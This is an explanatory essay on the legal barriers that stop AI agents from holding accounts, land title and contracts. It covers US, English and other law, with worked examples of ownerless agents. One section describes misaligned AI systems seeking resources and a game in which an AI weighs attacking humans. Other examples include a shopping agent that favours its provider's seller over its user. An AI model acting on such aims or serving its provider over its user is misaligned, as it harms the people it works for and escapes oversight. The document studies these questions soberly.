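# Legal barriers that stop AI agents from holding accounts, title and contracts

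## What the law asks of an owner, an account holder and a party to a contract

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods or signing up for services, with little or no human review of each step. Much of what people want agents to do involves bank accounts, property or contracts. The holder of an account, the owner of land and the parties to a contract must each be a legal person, which means a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law recognises as able to hold rights and duties. An AI agent is not a legal person, but the effect of this depends on the rule. Some rules shut an agent out unless a person comes forward, some hardly affect it as long as somebody takes responsibility for it, and some are never applied because nobody is in a position to check.

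### Persons, things and capacity

Most legal systems distinguish sharply between subjects, who hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on their status. When an object does something with legal consequences, such as a dog biting someone or a car rolling downhill, courts trace the effect to a subject who is responsible for it.

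Legal subjects are either natural persons or juridical persons. Natural persons are human beings, who qualify simply by being human (Chesterman, *From Slaves to Synths?*, 2026). Juridical persons are all other subjects, chiefly companies but also religious bodies, governments and a few unusual cases, such as temples in India and a river in New Zealand. (Common-law lawyers sometimes use "legal person" to mean only a company, but here it covers both kinds.) The unusual cases show that a legislature can give legal personality to almost anything, but they are weaker precedents for AI than they seem. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in the river's case is strictly an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and that the water itself remains an object.

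Capacity is the legal ability to make a binding contract or hold property, and legal persons have it in different degrees. A ten-year-old is a legal person and can own a house, but in most countries she cannot bind herself to a mortgage on it. An AI agent has no capacity at all because it is not a legal person, and understanding the mortgage better than the bank's staff do would not make it one.

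### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and can bind the principal by those acts. An employee sent to buy paper is an agent in this sense, and so is a broker who sells shares for a client. Such an agent is usually a person too, with her own duties, and the principal can sue her if she exceeds her instructions.

An AI agent does similar work without that standing. US law on electronic transactions accepts deals made by software but doesn't treat the software as a person. Chesterman writes that when an algorithm errs, the law attributes the error to the user, "just as a pen's mis-stroke binds the author, not the pen". *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup whose founder hands market research to an AI agent. The agent buys a dataset that the seller never delivers, so it has reason to seek a refund or sue.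 Kolt calls AI agents in this position "consumers of law", because they would use contracts and courts to get their tasks done. Under present law the contract and the claim both belong to the startup, so the startup has to bring the lawsuit, though the agent can draft the complaint.

### Control and title

Control of money is the technical power to dispose of it, while title is a right of ownership that courts will enforce against other people. A program that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet with $10,000 in it has control, because anyone who knows the key can spend the money, but it does not have title. Suppose an intruder copies the key and empties the wallet. If the program was trading for a dentist, the money was hers, and she can sue the thief and ask a court to freeze the coins wherever they turn up. If it was trading for nobody, the money is gone and no one can bring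 a case.

Lawmakers chose to require a person's name on bank accounts, and they could change that rule because the technology doesn't depend on it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that banks could let accounts deal with one another on proof of a passcode alone, with no person's name attached.

Lacking title hurts an agent even if nobody steals from it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, write that when an AI system makes a bargain on its own behalf today, the other side can refuse to perform without penalty, and if it does perform, the system's owner can take the proceeds. Under Fagan's proposals, an agent that belonged to no one could itself become someone's property, however much money it controlled. An untraceable program on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively would go to that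 person or firm. A program running in a large provider's cloud would go to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody, with a public bounty if nobody finds that worth the trouble.

### Who stands behind the agent

Three situations recur in every area of law that follows, and most rules treat them very differently.

An AI agent most often acts for an identified person, such as the founder in Kolt's example or someone who tells an assistant to renew a subscription. That person supplies the name, legal capacity and title that the law requires, and is held responsible for what the agent does. This still raises legal problems, but they are familiar and mostly concern what the person authorised.

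An agent can also act through a registered company. The company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, though an AI system may in practice make its decisions. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, observe that a state can dissolve the companies it creates, and they regard that power as an existing off-switch. Dissolution ends the company, but the software can keep running with the keys and passwords to what the company owned.

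An agent can also be ownerless, acting for no identifiable person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a system of registers and expiring credentials for AI agents, says this can happen when somebody sets an agent up to act on its own behalf, or when an agent outlives its principal or becomes detached from them. Under the proposal, the first kind of agent could not register, and the second would lose its authority once its credential expired or it failed to report back in time. Fagan's example of an agent that might lose its owner is an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them out and collects subscriptions, and that would keep running if the record of who owns it disappeared.

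When an agent without an owner causes harm, the injured party still needs somebody to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner dies and then does some damage. They cite maritime law as a precedent. Because the owners of a ship that causes harm may be far away or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and, if no owner responds, sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without, for example, gaining the right to vote.

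An action against a ship gives the ship no legal standing, as Alexander and colleagues point out. It lets a court settle the claims of people who are absent or unknown. The same kind of action was used in an 1828 case, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, without any suggestion that the casks had done wrong. The analogy to ships supports a way of reaching money that an ownerless agent controls, but not the idea that the agent could own the money or sue to recover it.

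### Four questions to put to a rule

"The law requires a person" can mean several things. A rule that a car-hire firm must see a driving licence before it hands over the keys helps to distinguish them.

The rule applies to the firm. A separate rule forbids unlicensed driving, and a country could have either one without the other. The difference matters for AI agents because a rule that applies to a bank or a registrar works whether or not the applicant can be punished, while a rule that applies to the agent itself leaves nobody to punish.

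A check made only when an account is opened shows little about who, or what, operates it a year later. Similarly, a car rental clerk who looks at a licence once, at the counter, can't tell from it who will drive the car the next day.

When a breach involves the car, the firm may pay a fine and the insurer may refuse a claim, but the customer can still use the car. In other cases, a breach can make a contract unenforceable, or lead a bank to freeze an account so that the customer can't use the money in it.

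A legal barrier matters a great deal when there is no lawful substitute for what it blocks. When there is one, the barrier may matter little, even if it has no loopholes. For example, someone without a driving licence can still take a taxi across town.

### Why AI safety researchers care

Some researchers expect that some AI systems will pursue aims their makers never intended, and plan well enough to make this dangerous. Such a system would seek resources, starting with computing time. If it needs people to hold property and sign contracts on its behalf, they can promise it a share of what it earns in return for useful work done openly. They can also ask what the money is for before they sign, or refuse to sign at all.

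The value of that bargaining position depends on how much the rules actually limit what an agent can do. An agent that can already rent servers and keep funds with no person involved gains little from the promise of a lawful account and loses little if it is refused one. Where a rule does limit the agent, both the promise and the refusal matter. The promise must also be believable, which the present rules make difficult because an AI system cannot enforce any deal that people make with it. Salib and Goldstein remark that AI companies are unlikely to give their obsolete systems bank accounts of their own unless the law requires it.

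Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, conclude that capable AI systems should receive the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injury. They reason from a game between humans and an AI. If both attack, each gets 1,000; if both hold back, each gets 3,000; if only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A treaty would not help, because the side that broke it would leave no court standing to enforce it. Small contracts avoid this problem. Suppose the AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time, each side gains 3, a court can enforce the deal, and they trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 that a surprise attack would have brought. The AI also needs property rights, because a payment is worthless if anyone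 may confiscate it. It needs the right to sue for injury because an offer from someone who is free to destroy you resembles a threat.

Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are illustrative, and they set discounting aside, remarking that it would generally only mean more trades. But more trades are not always enough. If each trade is worth a fixed fraction *d* of the one before, the total can never exceed 3/(1 − *d*), which passes 5,000 only when trades lose less than 0.06 per cent of their value from one round to the next. Parties who trade thousands of times a day might easily meet that condition, but parties who trade once a year would not. People must also have something left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they may, even to an AI that does every job better, as long as the AI runs short of something humans can live without, such as specialised chips. They accept that the argument fails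 if the AI runs short of energy, which humans also need.

Chesterman takes the opposite view on rights, arguing that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but none has to and for now none should. The concern is that manufacturers could use it to avoid accountability. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a crash victim to seek compensation from the car, which owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein partly answer this objection, because a system with its own property would have something to lose and courts could fine it as they fine companies. But a system with the right to own property might still own very little, and a maker who wanted to escape liability could deliberately release an agent with few assets. The disagreement is also partly about timing. Chesterman is judging today's systems, while Salib and Goldstein have in mind ones that can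 plan strategically and do serious damage, and they would rather grant the rights too early than too late.

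## Contracts: the US electronic transactions act and who is bound

For about a quarter of a century, American law has let two programs form a binding contract that no human has read, provided there is a person on each side. An AI agent acting for a principal easily meets this condition, so its own lack of legal capacity hardly matters. If the agent has no principal, the seller has no contract, even if the messages and payment are the same, because the agreement has only one party.

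### Deals that nobody has read

In the 1990s, a company that ordered parts by computer could not be sure that a court would enforce the order, because many statutes required paper and ink. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) gave states a model statute for removing such obstacles. The law firm Proskauer noted in 2025 that the District of Columbia and every state except New York had enacted it. New York's statute neither provides for contracts made by software nor prohibits them.

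The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to records "without review or action by an individual". The drafters had simple systems in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer sends an order when its information falls within set parameters, and a supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. An AI agent that chooses the supplier and negotiates the price fits the same definition. The drafters noted that programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

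Under section 14, the central rule, a contract can form between an electronic agent and a human, or between two electronic agents "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. This rules out the argument that nobody intended the deal when it was made, because the commissioners found the intention in the programming and use of the machine. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces the model wording. The Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts* rearranges it so that "the parties may form a contract" through their electronic agents, which makes it clearer whose contract it is.

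Ordinary contract law governs everything else, including what the terms mean and whether they are fair. The Act also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can be enough to show that they have.

### Whose act it was

Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. The commissioners gave three examples in which an order is attributed to the buyer: she types her name on an emailed order, her employee types it for her, or her computer issues the order when stock runs low. They conceded that the rule might seem obvious, but explained that it is meant to prevent anyone from attributing the order to the machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine".

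A "transaction" under the Act must also take place between two or more persons. The definition of "person" includes individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships and government agencies, and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity". Someone could argue that this last phrase covers an AI agent, but the argument would probably fail because the Act's drafters classed an electronic agent as a tool with no volition of its own.

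Congress adopted a similar rule in 2000. Under *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, the chapter of the U.S. Code usually called E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The contract therefore still needs a person whom the agent's action can legally bind. States that enact the uniform act may substitute it for E-SIGN's general rule, so the federal wording matters most in states that have not enacted it, such as New York.

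Attribution can fail even when a human was involved. The National Law Review describes a dispute in which LeafFilter relied on its website's terms, including an arbitration clause, against a man who was suing it. The court was not persuaded that he himself had used the site, and found too little evidence that a contract had formed. Such proof is harder to find if an AI agent browses from a rented server under an account name that identifies nobody. But this is a problem of evidence, because if the website's owner later finds the person who sent the agent, there was a contract from the start. If the agent has no owner, even a complete record of its clicks would not identify a person behind it.

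### Neither principal nor agent

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an AI agent is not a legal agent, even though it acts for somebody else. A computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, because both roles require a person. The Restatement treats the program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw. The Institute is a private body, but American courts often follow its summaries of case law.

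Under this classification, a person who deals with an AI agent cannot sue the agent itself if it exceeds its authority or invents a principal. With a human agent, there is nearly always somebody to sue. If she signs a contract without authority, the other party can usually sue her, because by presenting herself as an agent she implicitly warranted that she had it. If she claims to act for a principal who doesn't exist, she generally becomes a party to the contract herself. English courts reached a similar result in *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), where promoters who bought wine for a hotel company that had not yet been formed had to pay for it themselves.

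Desai (2026) doubts that software needs the discipline that agency law imposes on people. Modern software engineering, especially the division of work between a user's device and a provider's servers, addresses several of the usual worries in ways that Desai considers arguably stronger. This is a fair point about agents that a company hosts and can switch off, but it is weaker where nobody controls the server.

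### One purchase with a principal

Suppose an AI agent orders a refurbished storage server from a dealer for $8,000. It pays $2,000 at once, agrees to pay the remaining $6,000 in thirty days, and has the machine delivered to a rack in a commercial data centre.

In the first version, a wedding photographer has told the agent to find storage for up to $9,000. The contract is between her and the dealer, even if she never looked at the order. American sales law generally requires a signed record for goods worth $500 or more, and the electronic order can serve as one. The dealer can use her login, payment and instruction to show that the order was hers.

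The buyer owes the $6,000. If she keeps the server and doesn't pay, the dealer can sue her for the price. If she wrongly rejects it, the dealer can sell it to somebody else and claim the shortfall from her. If the drives don't work when the server arrives, she can reject it, recover her deposit and claim the extra cost of a replacement. The agent's only role is to provide records. Its lack of legal capacity doesn't affect the contract because the buyer has capacity.

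### The same purchase with nobody behind it

In the second version, the agent has no owner. It orders the server for its own use and pays the deposit from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it has the key to. The order is worded the same as before, and the dealer may not suspect anything until the thirty days are up.

Nobody owes the dealer the unpaid balance. The uniform act does not help, because there was no transaction between two persons, and E-SIGN's condition is not met, because there is no person to be bound. The result is the same under older contract law. In their comments on the Act, the commissioners quote a standard definition of an agreement as mutual assent "on the part of two or more persons", and here only the dealer has assented.

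A sensible lawyer would then look for a person behind the agent. Someone who started the agent, pays for its hosting or collects its earnings has arguably used it, and could be the buyer. If the agent acts for a company, the company is the buyer, even if an AI makes the company's decisions. The reference to a person "programing the machine" also gives the dealer an argument against a developer, though a weak one if the developer sold the software years ago and had no connection with the purchase. The case is harder if the agent's owner has died, because the dealer would have to persuade a court that an order placed after her death was still in some sense her act. These disputes are likely to be common, because every unpaid seller has a reason to deny that an agent is ownerless.

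If the search finds no one, the dealer must rely on property law and restitution. Restitution makes a person give up a benefit he received at another's expense without a legal basis for keeping it. It doesn't require a contract, but the recipient must be someone who can be sued. With no buyer to receive title, the dealer still owns the server and can demand it from the data centre. It cannot charge the agent for a month's wear, because the agent cannot be sued. It could claim from the data centre operator if the operator had used the server for its own business, but merely having it in the building is not much of a benefit.

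If the dealer had instead sold a month of computing time, there would be nothing to collect, because the electricity would be gone and the results would be on a disk that no person controls. A restitution claim would succeed only against someone who had taken those results and profited from them. Otherwise the dealer would need something like the proceeding against an agent's funds that Leibo and colleagues derive from ship arrest, but ordinary contract law has no such procedure.

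The lack of a contracting party harms the agent at least as much. A dealer who takes back the server would normally have to return the $2,000 deposit, but nobody has standing to claim it. A dishonest dealer could take the deposit and ship nothing. Prosecutors might pursue a firm that did this repeatedly, but the agent would still have no claim to the money. An honest seller who understood this would ask an ownerless agent for full payment in advance, and the agent would have good reason to refuse.

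### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Most disputes will involve principals who are easy to find and unhappy with what their agent bought. Proskauer describes a user who asks for running shoes under $100 and receives a £250 pair from Britain. Another user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, and the AI tool orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians.

If an agent is a tool, both users seem to be bound, as they would be if they had mistyped the order. Under agency law, the answer would depend on the agent's authority and the user's conduct. A human assistant with a $100 limit has no actual authority to spend £250, but the purchase can still bind her employer if his own conduct led the shop to reasonably believe she had authority. It also binds him if he ratifies it, for instance by wearing the shoes after learning what happened.

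The two approaches often agree. A shop cannot see a limit that the user typed into an app, and a user who gives an AI agent her card and lets it check out has arguably given the shop reason to trust it. The approaches differ when the agent uses powers that nobody gave it. Suppose the user asked only for a price comparison, but the agent found saved card details and placed an order. She did nothing to make the shop believe she had authorised a purchase, so by analogy with agency law she should not have to pay. On a strict tool theory she still might, because the agent was her tool. The Restatement does not treat a program as an agent, so the program's user has less protection than someone who hires a person.

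Section 10 of the uniform act deals with errors but does little for either shopper. If the parties have agreed on a procedure to catch errors and one of them skips it, the other can avoid the effect of any error the procedure would have caught. The section also protects a human who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on an automated site that offers no chance to correct the entry. She can avoid the order if she promptly reports the error, returns what she received as the seller reasonably directs, and has not benefited from it. The general law of mistake covers all other errors.

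The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section more broadly, as letting people avoid purchases made by their shopping agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text. The second provision covers an individual's own error in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person", and the commissioners wrote that an error by the electronic agent itself is a system error, which the provision doesn't cover. A shopper whose own assistant misunderstands her usually has to rely on the law of mistake.

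Under that law, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes it, a party who alone was mistaken can withdraw only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract, materially hurt her, and was not a risk that fell on her. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. The dog owner has a chance, because 101 two-packs is an odd order for a household. The buyer of the shoes has very little, since £250 is an ordinary price for a shop to charge. Both could also fail on the allocation of risk, because a court might well think that people who let software spend their money unsupervised have accepted that it will sometimes misunderstand them.

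An agent can also stay within its limits and still serve its user badly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The purchase itself is probably valid, so the user would have to seek a remedy from the provider, whose terms of service commonly disclaim responsibility for what the product does.

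### A ruling on tools and a dispute about losses

American courts have decided very little of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that they had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI. The ruling closest to an answer is the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals' decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon at the user's request. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, while the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, and sued under the federal anti-hacking statute.

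The court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won in the lower court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that "whoever" means a person. The assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. This reasoning matches that of the uniform act and suggests that judges find it natural to classify even a modern AI system as a tool. The ruling does not decide who must pay for what an assistant buys, because the judges were interpreting a hacking law at an early stage of the case. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be responsible for the access. They also left Amazon free to restrict AI agents through its terms of service.

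Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman think that waiting for such rulings is a mistake. The association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next* (2026) summarises their argument that courts will apply doctrines nobody designed for autonomous agents, with costly and inconsistent results. They want the businesses building these systems to create the missing infrastructure first, including a reliable record of what an agent agreed to and on whose authority. In an interview with Consumer Finance Monitor for *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), they discussed how ratification could bind companies to contracts that their agents negotiated, and how one error repeated across thousands or millions of purchases could lead to class actions. The association sells dispute resolution and has an interest in the outcome, but the point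 about records is sound, because all the rules on attribution and authority depend on someone being able to show what the user asked for.

People also disagree about who should bear the loss. At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The provider can fix the software and spread the cost over many customers, which an individual buyer can't do. But only the user knows what she meant by an ambiguous request, and she would have less reason to word it carefully if someone else always paid. In practice, the merchant may bear the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a merchant can lose a disputed card payment unless it proves that the cardholder authorised it, and predicts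 that merchants without such proof will block purchases by AI agents.

### England, Singapore and the United Nations model

English law has no counterpart to section 14 and has little need for one, because courts judge agreement by what each side's conduct would convey to a reasonable person and have long applied that test to machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing principles could accommodate contracts made by computer code. *Artificial Acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, reaches the same result for AI agents as American law. It concludes that an AI system cannot be an agent in law because it has no legal identity, and that people who use one to accept terms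 are bound by them if the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them.

Mistake is a harder issue, because the English rule depends on what a party knew. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when he meant a price per skin. The court did not hold him to that price because the buyer must have realised the error. When two programs trade, it is unclear whose knowledge a court should consider.

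Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded cryptocurrency by algorithm on an exchange that Quoine ran. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The program used this price when the exchange's order book had too few orders for it to calculate one. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the order book nearly empty. Quoine's system began buying ether on behalf of customers whose positions it was closing, and B2C2's program sold about 309 ether at roughly 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

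Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, since no sane customer would have agreed to such a price. The majority held that when programs do only what they are coded to do, what matters is what the programmer knew between writing the code and the trade. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin as a precaution and had not foreseen that anyone would accept it only by mistake. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them. Lord Mance dissented, saying that the court should have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

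The majority's test suits a program with a price written into it, but works less well for an agent built on a language model, where the developer chose no price and the user may have typed only "get me a good deal". Proskauer finds a similar weakness in the American comments, which trace intention to the "programming and use" of a machine as if programmer and user wanted the same thing. Lord Mance's approach avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the trade, but it would leave more automated bargains open to challenge.

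The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, and countries can choose whether to enact it. It attributes a system's action as the parties have agreed or, if they have not agreed, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The shoe shop would keep its sale because it knew of no limit, but the dog-food seller might lose its sale. This is neater than American law, but it too assumes that the system has a user, so an ownerless agent's contract still lacks a party.

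### Payment on delivery

Legal capacity probably matters less when payment and delivery happen together than when one side pays far in advance. Somebody who buys a drink from a vending machine rarely needs a court, and the seller rarely needs to know whose coins they were. An AI agent could buy computing time in the same way. At $2 an hour, paid hourly, neither side can lose more than about $2 if the other walks away. Paying for a year in advance at that rate would put $17,520 at risk.

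The argument is right for goods that can be bought in small amounts, arrive immediately and are easy to check, as computing time, simple data queries and message delivery often are. An AI agent needs all three to keep running. Whether a provider will sell them to an unidentified buyer depends on its identity checks and terms of service.

The argument fails when the buyer can't judge quality right away. An agent that buys a set of medical records may discover three weeks later that half of them are invented. The photographer could sue, but an ownerless agent could only stop buying from that seller. The seller is also at risk. If an ownerless agent uses an hour of computing time to damage the network, the $2 it paid won't cover the damage, and the seller has nobody to pursue for the rest.

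Other bargains cannot be simultaneous. Insurance policies and loans are promises about the future. A manufacturer who builds a part to order must either trust the buyer to pay or ask the buyer to trust it with a deposit. Software can hold a payment and release it on delivery, which helps if a program can verify delivery. A program can confirm that a file has arrived, but it is much harder for it to confirm that a roof no longer leaks. Even a perfect exchange protects the agent only until it ends, because the agent then controls the goods but does not hold title to them.

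Salib and Goldstein's case for contract rights rests on many small trades. If the trades are small enough to settle immediately, an AI system could get much of the gain without courts to enforce them, and contract rights would be worth less to it than their model implies. The rights would be worth far more to a system trying to borrow, insure itself or commission work that takes months.

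## Land: why a registry entry needs a legal person

Land can't be physically handed over the way a server can, so a buyer gets an entry in a public record and the right to have courts enforce it. Only a legal person can benefit from either. In most US counties, an official would probably file a deed that named an AI agent as the new owner, but the deed would have no effect. In England and Wales, the registry should reject the transfer before it is registered.

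An American county recorder keeps copies of deeds. The deed itself transfers the land, and recording it gives notice to everyone else. HM Land Registry, which covers England and Wales, keeps a list of owners, and a buyer becomes the legal owner only when the registry enters her name. (A few American states, including Minnesota and Hawaii, run registers of this kind alongside their recording offices.)

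### What a county recorder checks

Suppose the owner of an empty lot near San Francisco sells it for $90,000 to Juniper, an AI agent with no principal. She fills in a deed with "Juniper, an AI agent" as the grantee, the party receiving the land, and signs it in front of a notary. The notary checks her identity because she is the one transferring the land. The grantee doesn't normally sign the deed.

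She then takes the deed to the county recorder. San Mateo County's *Recording Requirements* says that staff check only whether a document meets recording requirements, such as whether the property is in the county, and not its "correctness or legal sufficiency". Public.Law's *Government Code section 27201* says that a recorder may not refuse a document for lack of legal sufficiency if the law allows that kind of document to be recorded, it contains enough information to index and it can be photographed legibly. An opinion of the California Attorney General traces this rule to a 1982 amendment. A recorder who wrongly refuses a document is liable for the resulting losses, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 27203*. A clerk who noticed the odd name would therefore have good reason to file the deed anyway.

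### A deed to nobody

Filing a deed that names an AI agent as the new owner does not transfer the land. The California Supreme Court held in *Rixford v. Zeigler* (1907) that a deed is generally void unless it names a human being or an artificial person, such as a company, that can own the land. The reason is that title cannot leave the grantor unless it passes to someone, as Justice Dodge explained in the Wisconsin case *City Bank of Portage v. Plank* (1910). Ohio legislators have proposed an express ban on AI systems owning property, but the ordinary rule already has that effect for land.

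A recent case shows how little paperwork helps when the named owner is not a legal person. Gail Quinn owned two acres in Worland, Wyoming. In 2018 she signed a deed to "M/G Enterprises", identified by a federal tax number. Kenneth Minshall, who had lived with her for most of four decades, said the business was his and the deed contained a typing error. But nobody had ever registered the business, under any spelling, in any state. After Quinn died, Minshall signed a second deed transferring the land from the business to himself, and her daughters contested his claim.

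In *Minshall v. Griffin* (2025), the Wyoming Supreme Court ruled against Minshall in an opinion by Justice Fenn. A valid deed needs a grantee who can take title at the time of the transfer, and a business with no legal existence cannot. Minshall conceded that both deeds in the case were invalid, but argued that Quinn's heirs had no right to challenge a deed she had signed herself. The court answered that this defence works only if the deed was valid to begin with. It upheld an order striking both deeds from the county records, and the land went to Quinn's estate. The business's tax number made no difference, and a number issued to an AI agent for some other purpose would presumably make none either. A later law giving AI systems property rights would not validate an earlier deed unless the law applied retrospectively, because the grantee must be able to take title when the transfer is made.

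A mistake in the grantee's name is less serious if a real buyer exists. In the Utah Supreme Court's *Sharp v. Riekhof* (1987), the trustees of a clinic's pension and profit-sharing funds had paid a developer $100,000 for land, but the deed named the trusts instead of the trustees. The court held that the deed had "conveyed no interest whatever", because a trust is an arrangement for holding property and cannot own anything itself. But it sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether to reform the deed, which means rewriting it to match the parties' intent, by naming the trustees.

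An AI agent's principal could ask for the same remedy. If the photographer who bought the storage server had sent her agent to buy a studio, and the agent had put its own name on the deed, she could ask a court to substitute hers, using her instructions and payment as evidence. Nobody could ask for this on Juniper's behalf, and there would be no name to substitute. The seller would still own the lot and have the $90,000.

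### The next buyer, the lender and the insurer

Recording settles disputes between valid deeds. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 1*, for example, a buyer who fails to record can lose the land to a later buyer who records first. But recording doesn't repair a deed that was void from the start.

Suppose Juniper tries to sell the lot a year later. The buyer's title company searches the index and finds a deed from the original seller to an AI agent. A careful company would refuse to insure a title that came through Juniper, and would ask for a new deed from the original seller or a court judgment on who owns the land. A bank would also be reluctant to lend, because a mortgage granted by someone who doesn't own the land gives the bank no security.

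The original seller's creditors could also claim the land, and Juniper could not appear in court to oppose them. In the Utah case, a creditor won a judgment against the developer two years after the sale. If the deed was void, the developer still owned the land at that point, so the creditor had a claim to it. The trustees had to fight this claim even though they had paid in full and recorded their deed within two days.

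Insurance on a building could fail too. In a 1940 Michigan Supreme Court case, a property policy was void unless the insured was the "unconditional and sole" owner. The insurer disputed a claim partly on that ground, so the judges had to work through a chain of deeds. They treated one deed as having no legal effect because its grantee did not exist. Someone who insured a building for an AI agent would risk the same argument from the insurer after a fire.

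### How England and Wales register a buyer

Suppose Juniper agrees to buy a small workshop in Leeds. The seller signs a transfer, and a conveyancer, a lawyer authorised to handle property sales, applies to register it. Under HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 67*, the application must account for the identity of both the seller and the buyer. If a conveyancer represented the buyer, the application gives that conveyancer's details. If nobody did, the conveyancer who applies must either confirm that sufficient steps have been taken to verify the buyer's identity, supply an identity form, or explain why an exception applies. Another conveyancer or certain other professionals, including doctors, dentists and members of Parliament, can complete the form. If the evidence is missing, the registry may cancel the application.

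The exceptions would not help Juniper, because they only excuse an existing party from proving who it is. Land worth £6,000 or less doesn't require an identity form, and the registry can waive the form where providing one is impracticable, for instance when a tenant has abandoned a lease.

The registry designed these checks to catch fraud, and according to its guidance the fraudster is usually the supposed seller. It relies on conveyancers to do most of the checking, so its own staff may see only a name and a law firm's reference. It keeps tightening the rules. The list of changes to HM Land Registry's *Evidence of identity (PG67)* (2008) shows that the version of 2 November 2026 requires professionals other than conveyancers who vouch for someone to be in practice, and the registry may ask them for proof.

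In New Zealand, land can be transferred only to a natural person or a legal entity. *Transferee must be a natural person or legal entity*, from Land Information New Zealand (LINZ), warns that the registry will reject a transfer to anything else or require the responsible lawyer to correct it. Even a trust or an ordinary club needs special legislation before it can appear on the register in its own name.

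If an English official registered Juniper by mistake, the entry would have more legal effect than a filed deed has in California. Colby explains in *Land registration in retrospect* that the Land Registration Act 2002 treats the registered proprietor as holding the title, even if the transfer was defective. But the rule applies when the registry enters a person as proprietor, so it is doubtful that an AI agent would get any title under it. The seller could also ask a court or the registry to correct the mistake. Until it was corrected, the workshop would be almost impossible to sell or mortgage, because a buyer or lender would need a deed from the registered proprietor and Juniper cannot execute one.

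### Owning through a company or a trustee

A properly formed company can own land, whoever or whatever makes its decisions. *The Land Registration Rules 2003* (2003) require a company registered in Britain to state its registered number when it applies to become a proprietor. Under *Part 14 Miscellaneous and Special Cases* (2010), certain other corporations must produce their charter or similar documents to show that they have the power to hold and sell land. The registry must also be satisfied that a foreign company has a legal personality distinct from its members, according to FormEvo's *Overseas companies and limited liability partnerships* (2017). These rules don't require the registry to check whether a human runs the company. American recorders don't check that a company exists, which is how Minshall's deeds got into the county's records.

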